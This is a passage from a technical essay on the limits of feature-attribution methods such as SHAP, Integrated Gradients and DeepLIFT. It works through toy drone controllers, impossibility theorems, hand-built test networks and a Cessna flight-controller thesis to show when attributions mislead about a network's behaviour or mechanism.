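At $e = 1$, $w = 2$ it outputs $7 - 5 - 2 = 0$, and it also outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Its two readings act separately, so the Shapley values are $7 - 5 = +2$ for the height error and −2 for the climb rate. Integrated Gradients averages the slope in $e$, which is $7 - 10e$, on the way from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 (7 - 10t)\,dt = 2.$$

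Controllers A and B therefore have the same action, the same baseline action and the same attributions by both methods. But B's slope in $e$ at this point is $7 - 10 = -3$, where A's is +2. Here is the thrust each would give at other height errors, with the climb rate still at 2:

| Height error | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | −2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +1 | +2 |
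| Controller B | −2 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.35 | −2.75 | −8 |

The difference could cause a drone to crash. When the drone is not climbing, controller B pushes it up if the height error is between 0 and 1.4 metres, and down if the error is larger. If a gust knocked the drone 2 metres below target, the controller would push it further down.

Controller B also passes the subset-removal test, Sensitivity-n, for every subset of its readings. The test only moves a reading all the way back to its baseline, and both controllers respond identically to that. The +2 correctly describes the comparison between a drone a metre low and one at its target height, but it doesn't measure what happens when the drone is 1.1 metres low.

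The sign of an attribution can change with the population used for comparison, while the model and the input stay the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers people who want to know how to change their data to get a better score, and uses the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ at $x_2 = 4$. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, $x_2^2$ averages 13 and the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $13 - 16 = -3$. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is −8 in both cases, so raising $x_2$ lowers the score.

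### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that pairs like A and B are unavoidable. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether slightly more height error would raise or lower the thrust. The engineer applies some rule to the attributions to choose between these two hypotheses. The rule can be as simple as checking the sign or arbitrarily complex, and it may involve chance.

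Call "raise" the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is its probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of rejecting it when it is false. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the controllers that fit the hypothesis in question. An engineer who ignored the attributions and answered "lower" with probability $p$ would have sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that, for any attribution method that is complete and linear, no rule can do better:

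$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this condition because they can represent piecewise-linear functions with bends wherever training puts them. The second is that the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood that the hypothesis is about. For example, if the hypothesis concerns height errors between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, a baseline with the drone at its target height meets this condition because its height error is zero.

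The drone example illustrates the idea of the proof. For any slope $s$, we can build a controller $u = g(e) - w$, where $g$ consists of two straight pieces. The first runs from 0 at $e = 0$ to $2 - 0.1s$ at $e = 0.9$. The second continues from there with slope $s$ to $e = 1.1$, so it passes through 2 at $e = 1$. The height error $e$ affects $u$ only through $g$, which has no other input, so both methods attribute $g(1) - g(0) = 2$ to it for every $s$. With $s = 2$, this is controller A. With $s = -3$, the controller's $g$ rises to 2.3 and then falls, much as B does.

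The falling controller and controller A both have attributions (+2, −2) at $e = 1$, $w = 2$. Suppose the rule outputs "lower" with probability $p$ given these attributions. It is then correct for the falling controller with probability $p$ and for controller A with probability $1 - p$. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case probabilities of a correct answer, so they can't exceed these values, and their sum is at most 1.

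Completeness fixes the total change in the controller's output between the baseline and the input. Whatever the controller does near the input, its builder can choose its behavior between 0 and 0.9 to make up the rest of that total. Computing the Shapley values exactly would not help, since the +2 is already exact. Controllers that behave identically near the input can also have very different attributions, because they can differ between 0 and 0.9.

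### Moving the baseline closer

The second assumption suggests solving this by choosing a baseline inside the neighbourhood. With the baseline (0.9, 2), the height error's attribution is +0.2 under controller A and −0.25 under controller B. Dividing by the 0.1 metres between baseline and input gives 2 and −2.5, close to the true slopes of 2 and −3.

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes a similar method called Neighbourhood SHAP, which draws its reference points from near the input instead of from the whole population. The attributions depend on which side of the input those points lie. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* tried a background distribution centred on the input, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and got nonzero attributions only for functions with strong curvature or a similar nonlinearity. On the drone, that background gives controller A attributions of (0, 0),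 because the effects of the neighbours above and below cancel. Controller B gets about +0.31 for the height error. This value comes entirely from the curvature of $-5e^2$ and has the opposite sign to the slope.

A single nearby baseline avoids this cancellation, but the attribution it gives is little more than the result of slightly changing the height reading and running the controller again.

### How often does this happen?

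Worst-case theorems don't show whether the worst case occurs in practice. Training doesn't select networks for making an attribution method fail, so trained networks may be much better behaved than the worst case the proof allows.

A rough calculation for a simple family of controllers suggests that a wrong sign need not be rare. Suppose thrust depends on height error through $ae + be^k$, where $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on 0. With a baseline of 0, the attribution at $e = 1$ is $a + b$, but the slope there is $a + kb$. The two have opposite signs in about 10% of these controllers when $k = 2$, about 19% when $k = 5$, and nearly 25% when $k$ is very large. The share rises because the function bends more sharply near the input as $k$ grows, so its total change is less closely related to its slope there.

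Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using two tasks. The first, recourse, was to decide whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. The second, spurious feature detection, was to decide whether the output near the example depends on a feature at all. They compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients with three methods that are not complete: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs at altered inputs.

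SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little or no better than random guessing. The other three methods did better in some cases. This is expected for at least the gradient methods among them, because both tasks concern behaviour near the input, which is what those methods measure.

None of these experiments involved a control task. The theorem applies to controllers because it doesn't depend on what the network is for, but the experiments' error rates don't carry over. A controller with a handful of readings, trained to act smoothly, might be close to linear over most of its range, and the curves that de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen plotted for the Cessna were close to straight lines. But controllers have limits that most classifiers lack. Once a motor is at full thrust, the height error can have a large positive attribution even though a larger error wouldn't change the action. An engineer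 who used that attribution to answer the spurious-feature question would get the wrong answer, even with an ordinary controller.

The nearest evidence from control comes from video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that when researchers used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents, the explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. They turned such explanations into hypotheses about what would happen if the game were different, and tested them for three types of saliency map on Atari games. They recommend using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it. This is only indirect evidence about SHAP, because the scores in a saliency map need not sum to a particular value, but the mistake in both cases is to treat a score for the present state as a claim about other states.

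### Which controllers escape?

If an engineer knows that a controller is linear, the attributions can predict how its action would change. Dividing each attribution by the reading's distance from its baseline gives the exact slope, so controller A's slopes are $2/1 = 2$ and $-2/2 = -1$. The division is needed even to find the slope's sign. With the baseline (2, 4), controller A's height error has an attribution of −2, but its distance from the baseline is −1, so the slope is still +2.

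Enouen and Liu (2025) are more favourable to SHAP in *InstaSHAP*. They argue that critics have identified SHAP's failures one by one without noticing that additive models explain them. In their account, SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models exactly when the models have no interactions between features. As a practical check, they propose training a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data. They say SHAP can generally be trusted if this model matches the original's accuracy or reproduces its outputs, and advise caution otherwise.

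Controller B has no interactions, so it would pass this check, yet its attributions at (1, 2) are the same as controller A's. The two results are consistent only if "SHAP" means the attributions at all inputs. Over all inputs, controller B's attribution for height error is $7e - 5e^2$, which is its control law, and the full curve is clearly different from $2e$.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that a single explanation is not enough even for additive models. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be, meaning that the functions matching both the output and the explanation form a less complex set than those matching the output alone. Complexity here means the ability to fit random labels. SHAP values at one input fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and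 for sums of such trees with one tree per feature. The reason is close to the one behind the impossibility theorem. SHAP values at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one reading with that input, so a deep enough tree can vary freely everywhere else.

The check has another weakness when readings are correlated. Enouen and Liu, who work with conditional SHAP, show that some additive models then have interactions as they define them. Controller A, for example, is fully additive, but its conditional attributions still changed sign when height error and climb rate had a correlation of 0.9. Passing the check therefore doesn't guarantee that conditional attributions point in the right direction.

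Many engineers already look at more than one explanation. A dependence plot shows a feature's attribution against its value over many states, and de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen drew such plots for the Cessna. If the network is additive and the attributions use a fixed baseline or marginal filling, the plot shows the feature's term in the control law, up to a constant. If the network isn't additive, the plot's slope can have the wrong sign.

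For example, each extra metre of height error adds $w^2$ to the thrust of controller D, $u = ew^2 - 2w$, so more height error never lowers the thrust. From the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley value of the height error is $ew^2/2$. Suppose the flight record contains the states (0.5, 3), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The height error's attributions are then 2.25, 2 and 1. They fall as the height error grows because the climb rate falls at the same time, which the plot doesn't show.

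The same thing happens in trained models. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict heart disease and compared one patient with the 50 most similar ones. In one example, the attributions for age rose with age, so a doctor would have concluded that the model predicts higher risk for older patients. But when they increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk went down. Changing the age also changed the attributions of other features, which the plot for age doesn't show.

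Their remedy is an explanation card, which shows the dependence plot with a check on it. For every patient in the neighbourhood, the software varies the age, keeps everything else fixed and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest of these changes as an envelope around the plot. The doctor may read the plot as the model's response to age if the envelope is narrow, but not if it is wide.

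They also prove that attributions can show when a model is nearly additive in some region. Suppose that, for each of $d$ features, fixing the feature's value leaves an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$ in its attribution. Then some additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. This bound is useful for two readings, where $d^2$ is 4. For a drone state of 17 numbers, $d^2$ is 289, so the remaining variance must be tiny for the bound to be useful.

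### Readings that matter but get zero

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have used a different approach, formal logic, to criticize SHAP. They first ask which features determine a prediction. A set of features is an abductive explanation if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and no smaller subset does the same. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

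Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features that are each 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$. At the input (1, 1) the first feature settles everything, and changing the second makes no difference. To find the SHAP scores, average over the four equally likely inputs:

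| Known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/4 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Revealing $x_1$ raises the average by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its score is 0 even though it is the feature that matters. The score of $x_2$, which doesn't matter, is 1/4.

Controller C's two zeros arose from the same kind of cancellation, but this example is worse because it also gives credit to the wrong feature. Létoffé and colleagues describe the same defect in a function that has no jumps between 0 and 1. It takes two continuous inputs, and there is a limit on how steeply it can change. At (1, 1), raising the first input raises the output and no change to the second alone has any effect, yet the first scores zero and the second does not. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) also proves that, for every even number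 of features from four up, some yes-or-no function has a relevant feature with a score of zero and an irrelevant one with a nonzero score.

The examples show that a Shapley value of zero does not prove that a reading has no influence, and people treat it as proof often enough to make the point worth proving. An obvious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reply that they cannot see what meaning a score could have if it is zero for a feature of paramount importance and still does not mislead people. This goes too far, because the zero is correctly calculated and has a meaning, as the average of +1/4 and −1/4.

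Their solution keeps the Shapley formula but changes the characteristic function. The new $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. For models with a numerical output, the user chooses how large a change in output to tolerate. In the example above, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

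This corrects the zeros but does not help an engineer predict the drone's thrust. For controller A at (1, 2), fixing either reading while the other varies freely does not guarantee an action of 0, so both readings are needed and each scores 1/2. Controllers B and C get the same scores, as does $u = 100\,(2e - w)$. The corrected scores do not indicate a direction and are not in units of thrust. Létoffé and colleagues intend this, since they ask, among other properties, that the scores not depend on the particular values of the output.

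The guarantee is also hard to check for a large network. Their tool, nuSHAP, can check a sample of inputs instead, but then a feature that looks irrelevant may be irrelevant only in that sample. They compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets and concluded that the two have essentially no correlation, as *The Explanation Game* (2025) also reported. However, the agreement varied between datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1 based mainly on the top few features, the average was 0 for handwritten digits but 0.84 for a well-known dataset of iris flowers. A disagreement between two rankings also doesn't establish which one is better for a given purpose.

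### Asking the controller directly

Anyone with the controller's software can find out what the drone would do at another height error by entering that error and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues give this as their main practical advice. They say that once someone has stated the task concretely, evaluating the model many times can outperform far more complicated attribution methods.

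The hard part is stating the task precisely. "Does height error matter?" is too vague to test, but an engineer can test whether thrust increases with height error everywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 metres when the climb rate is 2 metres per second. Running the controller at 5-centimetre steps across that range takes 21 evaluations. This takes about 0.15 milliseconds at 7 microseconds each, the time that one of the networks described earlier needs to compute a command. Controller A's thrust rises at every step, but the engineer finds the problem in controller B, whose thrust starts to fall after 0.7 metres.

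A grid can miss changes between its points, so a guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Over this range, controller B's slope is never steeper than 8. Every height error lies within 2.5 centimetres of a tested one, so the thrust there differs from a tested value by at most $8 \times 0.025 = 0.2$. For a trained network, an engineer can calculate a limit on the slope from the weights, but it is often far larger than the true maximum slope, in which case the same guarantee requires a much finer grid.

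The slope at a single point needs a similar safeguard. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are, in their sense, uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative when both the slope and its rate of change are limited. Controller B's slope changes by 10 for every metre of height error, so a prediction based on the slope at $e = 1$ is off by $5h^2$ when the error grows by $h$ metres. If the error grows by 10 centimetres, the predicted change in the action is −0.3 and the true change is −0.35. If it grows by a metre, the predicted change is −3 and the true change is −8.

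The engineer should then repeat the test at other climb rates, since a controller like D responds to height error differently at each one. A grid of 21 values for each reading takes 441 evaluations, or about 3 milliseconds, and maps both readings together. This does not scale. For a drone state of 17 numbers, the costs are:

| What the engineer varies | Evaluations | Time at 7 microseconds each |
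|---|---|---|
| One reading at a time | 357 | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Every pair of readings | 59,976 | 0.4 seconds |
| All 17 readings together | about $3 \times 10^{22}$ | over 6 billion years |

For anything beyond pairs, random sampling is more realistic. The engineer can draw 300 states from the conditions the drone might meet and check in each one whether 10 centimetres of extra height error lowers the thrust. This takes 600 evaluations, or about 4 milliseconds. If the thrust never drops, the engineer can be 95% confident that it drops in less than 1% of such conditions. The sample could still miss a rare failure, or one that occurs only in conditions nobody thought to include.

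The engineer also has to decide which inputs to hold fixed. If the drone has two altimeters, the engineer would change both readings together to see how the controller would act at a lower altitude, but only one reading to see how it would act if an altimeter were faulty. These two changes could shift the controller's action in opposite directions.

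## Do the attributions reveal the mechanism inside the network?

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients cannot reveal a network's mechanism, because they give identical attributions to any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and think every attribution method should have it.

Shapley values are calculated from a characteristic function $v$, and every $v(S)$ comes from running the network on some inputs and recording the outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs for all inputs therefore have the same Shapley values, as long as the analyst fills in missing readings the same way for both. Integrated Gradients uses the slopes of the output, which also depend only on the function the network computes. Software calculates these slopes by working back through the network's intermediate steps, but by the chain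 rule, two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes even if their intermediate steps differ.

### Two networks for one controller

Controller A computes $u = 2e - w$. One network could do this by weighing the two readings separately and adding $2e$ and $-w$. Call it the direct network. A forecasting network could instead start by computing

$$\hat e = e - \frac{w}{2}.$$

If the drone keeps climbing at the same rate, it will rise $w/2$ metres in the next half second, so $e - w/2$ is the height error at the end of that time. The network then doubles this forecast, which gives $2(e - w/2) = 2e - w$ again.

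| At $e = 1$, $w = 2$ | Direct network | Forecasting network |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values | $2e = 2$ and $-w = -2$ | $\hat e = 1 - 1 = 0$ |
| Action | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution of $e$ | +2 | +2 |
| Attribution of $w$ | −2 | −2 |

For both networks, the attributions suggest that two readings have opposing effects on the thrust. That is a fair description of the direct network, where one term raises the thrust and another lowers it by the same amount. For the forecasting network, it is more accurate to say that there is no expected error to correct, because the drone is on course to reach its target height in half a second.

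An engineer with access to the internal values can tell the networks apart. Suppose the engineer sets the climb rate to 0 but holds the forecast at 0, its value before the change. The forecasting network still outputs 0, because the readings affect the thrust only through the forecast. If the engineer lets the forecast update, it rises to 1 and the thrust rises to 2. The direct network has no internal value that blocks the effect of both readings when held fixed. Holding its height term at 2 while the climb rate drops to 0 gives a thrust of 2.

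This test shows that everything passes through one number, but it doesn't show that the number is a forecast. The number is also half the thrust command, and in such a small network there is no reason to prefer one description over the other. Calling it a forecast would be easier to defend if the network also used it for something else, such as switching on a warning light when it predicted that the drone would overshoot.

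The difference between the networks matters if a part fails. If the forecast were stuck at 0, the drone would apply hover thrust at any height, whereas if the direct network's height term were stuck at 0, the drone would still resist climbing and sinking.

The difference in mechanism also matters if the controller keeps learning in flight, because the same training step can make two networks act differently even if their actions and attributions previously matched in every state. Suppose the training target in the state (1, 2) is a thrust of 1 instead of 0. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output. With a step size of 0.1, the direct network becomes $2.1e - 0.8w$ and outputs 0.5. The forecasting network becomes $2.4e - 0.2w$ and outputs 2, overshooting the target. Its first weights act through the doubling step, so they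 change by twice as much, and the doubling step then doubles the effect of that change on the output.

### DeepLIFT and the wiring

DeepLIFT passes credit back through the network's units, so its attributions can depend on how those units are connected. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

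The two networks' internal values differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so they compute the same function. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +1.5, −0.5 | +1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | +1.5, −0.5 | +1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | +1.5, −0.5 | +2, −1 |

The first network subtracts the 1 in its last unit. The signal entering that unit rises from −1 to 1, but the unit's output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the attributions to both inputs. The second network subtracts the 1 from $x_1$ before combining it with $x_2$, so DeepLIFT reduces only the attribution to $x_1$.

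Sundararajan and colleagues say the discrepancy arises because the chain rule fails for ratios of differences. Their formula for this is wrong, because along a single chain such ratios cancel just as ordinary fractions do. The discrepancy comes from units where several signals meet, because DeepLIFT has to split the credit among them, and the split depends on what happened to each signal earlier.

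Not all SHAP methods are guaranteed to be implementation-invariant. Kernel SHAP is, apart from sampling error, because it uses only the network's outputs. Deep SHAP is built on DeepLIFT and has no such guarantee.

DeepLIFT does not reveal the mechanism. It gives (+2, −2) for both the direct and the forecasting network because both are linear. Even where its attributions differ, as in the table, one cannot tell from (+2, −1) where the network subtracts the 1.

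Equivalent networks can also get different attributions by accident. Suppose the forecasting network uses ReLUs and represents its forecast as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat e) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\hat e)$. The forecast is 0 all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so both ReLUs stay at their kink. As with controller C, common software would then give Integrated Gradients of (0, 0) instead of (+2, −2). At a climb rate of 1.9, it gives the correct attributions, (+2, −1.9).

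### When the function is enough

Many users have no reason to care about the mechanism. Someone who wants to know how much thrust the drone applies, and which readings account for it, is asking about the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network often has more weights than it needs, so training from different random starting values can produce different weights for the same function. An explanation that changed for that reason would be less useful to these users. If a manufacturer compressed a certified controller without changing any of its outputs, the explanation on file should still hold.

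Beechey and colleagues see it as an advantage of Shapley values that models with identical outputs get consistent attributions. But they warn that the values do not reveal "causal mechanisms or the internal reasoning behind the agent's choices". Sundararajan and colleagues also say they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

Attributions can still suggest what to look for inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, which was suspicious because an atom's neighbours should matter. The researchers had to inspect the architecture to find the cause. The network did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs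 of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

Beechey and colleagues also test a guess suggested by attributions, but they do so without examining the network's internals. Their agent plays Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid with two hidden mines. In one position, the unopened squares that hid mines had negative attributions for the agent's expected reward. A natural guess is that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it and hit the mine. To test this, they computed each square's attribution for the probability of opening that same square, and found that the unopened squares had positive attributions. This supports the guess about what the agent does, but doesn't show how it chooses its moves, because an agent that works out where the mines are and one that has memorised every position would pass the test equally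 well if they chose the same moves.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Researchers can test whether attributions pick out the right inputs only if they know which inputs the network uses. Designing the training data does not guarantee that they know this. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly ignored the centre would have failed a test that assumed the network used both.

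Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves. In their main design, the network has to name the most common colour in an image of coloured patches on a plain background. It is built up as follows:

- A few ReLUs detect one whole number. Their output is 1 if the input equals that number and 0 for any other whole number.
- Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, feed a unit that outputs 1 only if all three match, so it detects one exact colour.
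- Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour.
- The last step, a softmax, turns the counts into probabilities. A pixel of the named colour raises that colour's probability, and a pixel of any other patch colour lowers it.

One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image classifier. Its output depends on every pixel in the patch but not on the background.

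Zhang and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 by how much of its attribution fell on the relevant pixels and how many of those pixels it covered. A method needed 0.5 to pass. Deep SHAP passed when they ignored the signs, but failed when they scored positive or negative attributions separately. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This would be a serious fault for a controller, because the sign indicates whether a reading raised or lowered the thrust.

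Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black, the usual default. Background pixels match the grey baseline, so their attribution is always zero, but they differ from the black baseline and can receive nonzero attribution. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, failed in the same way.

LIME first groups an image's pixels into segments, and whether it passed depended on the segmentation software. With one program it failed at 0.5, with another it passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6, and with a third it passed at both.

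The same set-up can also test the scores used to evaluate attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues built a second version of the network that behaves unpredictably when given a colour it was not designed for, as a trained network might. They then ranked the attribution methods by each of three common scores and correlated each ranking with the one based on the known answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly.

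| Score | Network that ignores unknown colours | Network that reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion score was nearly useless in the second case. This fits Picard and colleagues' earlier finding that insertion scores come largely from heavily altered images.

These results apply only partly to controllers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones. Their number detectors respond only within 1 of their target, on a scale from 0 to 255, so the output is flat almost everywhere between two colours. This flatness puts methods that use slopes at a disadvantage, and it is quite unlike the output of a controller whose thrust changes smoothly with height.

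In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand, but they test attributions against the pixels that affect the output, and those pixels depend only on the function the network computes. They built the counting stage with equal and with unequal weights, and the relevant pixels are the same in both versions. A method could therefore get a perfect score without indicating that the network detects colours and counts pixels.

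### What did the Cessna controller learn?

Van Zijl (2022) concluded from a SHAP analysis that a neural controller for a simulated Cessna Citation had learnt linear control laws. This Delft University of Technology thesis, *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, preceded de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen's work on flight near the stall.

The controller keeps learning in flight, so its weights keep changing, whereas SHAP needs a fixed network. Van Zijl's solution was to pick out the parts of a 270-second flight in which the weights barely moved, and to freeze them at their values in the middle of each part. The network that moves the elevator has ten hidden units and four inputs: pitch rate $q$, angle of attack $\alpha$, pitch angle $\theta$, and the difference between the pitch rate and the requested one, $q_{\text{ref}}$. In each part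 of the flight, van Zijl used Deep SHAP and plotted every reading's attribution against its value. The points fell on straight lines. Averaged over the flight, the slopes give the law

$$\delta_e = -0.408\,q - 0.137\,\alpha + 0.054\,\theta + 0.746\,(q - q_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\delta_e$ is the elevator's deflection from its trim setting, the position that holds the aircraft steady. No constant is needed, because the network has no biases and outputs zero when all its inputs are zero.

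In one of two checks on the result, Van Zijl compared the frozen network's output along the recorded flight with the sum of the SHAP values plus the baseline, and with the output of the linear law using the slopes for that part of the flight. All three matched. Completeness already guarantees that the SHAP values plus the baseline add up to the network's output, so the agreement does not verify the SHAP values, although Van Zijl took it to verify both them and the linear law. The match with the linear law does show that the frozen network is very close to linear over the states the aircraft visited. It does not confirm each slope separately, because different laws can agree on a record in which the readings move together, as $2e - w$ and $100\,(2e - w)$ did for the drone.

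The other check was to let the averaged linear laws fly the aircraft. They kept it stable through a similar flight. The ailerons moved almost exactly as before and sideslip stayed within 0.2 degrees, but the pitch rate was noticeably further from the requested value, which van Zijl attributes to the loss of adaptation. This is a much stronger test than comparing outputs, because small errors could have built up and carried the aircraft into states that the original controller never visited.

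So the claim about the function is well supported for ordinary flight. It is also less surprising than it sounds, because the network's last unit applies a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near the middle. The elevator moved little more than a degree from trim on that flight, against a limit of about 20 degrees, and in that range the curve departs from a straight line by roughly a tenth of a percent. Van Zijl suggests that the simple network and the simple task explain the linearity, and the small deflections probably helped.

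The meaning of a single slope is less secure. Van Zijl calls the negative slope for pitch rate destabilising in itself, since it moves the elevator so as to raise the nose when the nose is already rising. The suggested reason is that the controller has learnt to counteract the aircraft's natural damping. But pitch rate appears twice in the law. Collecting the terms gives

$$\delta_e = 0.338\,q - 0.137\,\alpha + 0.054\,\theta - 0.746\,q_{\text{ref}},$$

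and now the slope for pitch rate is positive. Van Zijl does note that the controller as a whole is stabilising, because the slope for the error is larger. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen plotted the requested pitch rate instead of the error, found a positive slope for pitch rate, and called it stabilising. They studied different flight conditions, so the laws need not be the same, but the change of inputs alone is enough to reverse the sign. A story about what the controller has learnt to counteract should not depend on that choice.

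### From the function to the mechanism

Van Zijl says that the method explains the "what" and leaves the "why" to expert judgement. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen go further and conclude that SHAP can capture the controller's "inner workings", but their evidence, like van Zijl's, is about inputs and outputs.

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen rebuilt linear laws from the SHAP values and compared them with the recorded actions. At a sideslip angle of 13 degrees, the rebuilt laws closely matched the actions of the ailerons and the rudder. Near the stall, they matched those of the elevator poorly. In one manoeuvre the elevator moved with two frequencies at once, and the linear law reproduced only one of them. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen suspected that the weights had changed too much within the period they analysed, even though no weight had varied by more than 8% of the largest one. When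 they divided the period into shorter parts, each with its own frozen weights, the fit improved.

This supports their view that the controller keeps switching between nearly linear laws. The improved fit is some evidence because the slopes came from the weights at each moment and were not tuned to the recorded actions, in which case more slopes would fit any record better. An engineer could test the network more directly, without SHAP, by freezing the weights once and running it on a grid of its four inputs. With 21 values per input, this takes 194,481 evaluations, or less than 2 seconds at 7 microseconds each, and would show where the frozen network is linear and where it is not.

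Even a perfect linear fit would not reveal the mechanism. Ten hidden units can produce a straight line because each stays within its linear range, or because the bends in several units cancel. The two cases could behave the same in ordinary flight but differently in an emergency. In a small example of this problem from the thesis, the weights in two successive parts of the flight differed enough for van Zijl's procedure to separate them. The slopes were nearly the same, however, so the attributions did not show the change inside the network.

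Another experiment in the thesis does lead to a claim about the mechanism. After 67 seconds of flight, van Zijl made the simulation pass on only a quarter of each aileron command. The controller adapted within about 50 seconds, and the aileron slopes became steeper, as they should. But the rudder slopes also became steeper, although the rudder was working normally, and sideslip grew to about half a degree. Van Zijl suspects this happened because the two outputs share hidden units, and proposes separate networks as a remedy.

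SHAP exposed the change in the rudder's behaviour, and shared hidden units are a plausible cause, but the attributions cannot show that they caused it. An engineer could test this by restoring only the weights leading into the hidden units to their values before the fault. The shared units would be responsible if the rudder's slopes returned to normal, but if the slopes stayed steep, the cause would lie in the weights between the hidden units and the rudder.

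### Attributions to hidden units

Attribution methods can also start from a network's hidden units, using the same formulas with the hidden values in place of the readings. For the drone at (1, 2), the direct network's hidden values are 2 and −2, with attributions of +2 and −2. The forecasting network's only hidden value is 0, the same as at the baseline, so its attribution is 0. Both sets sum to zero, but they now differ, so the engineer can tell the networks apart.

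The zero attribution means that the forecast is the same as at the baseline, not that it is irrelevant. An intervention shows that the forecast affects the thrust. If the engineer records the forecast in the state (1, 0), where it is 1, and inserts that value while the drone is at (1, 2), the thrust rises from 0 to 2.

Hilton and colleagues (2020) combined the two steps in *Understanding RL Vision*. They studied an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. They applied Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer and grouped its units into a small number of features, many of which responded to recognisable objects. Then they edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards. The edited agents failed more often because of those hazards, which is evidence that the network used the features as the attributions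 suggested.

More recently, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied the forecasting test on a larger scale in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a trained agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained simple linear classifiers to read the agent's future moves from its hidden values, and found what looked like a plan. Because a classifier can pick up information that the network never uses, they also changed the hidden values to represent a different plan. The agent's behaviour changed accordingly, so the plan counts as part of the mechanism.

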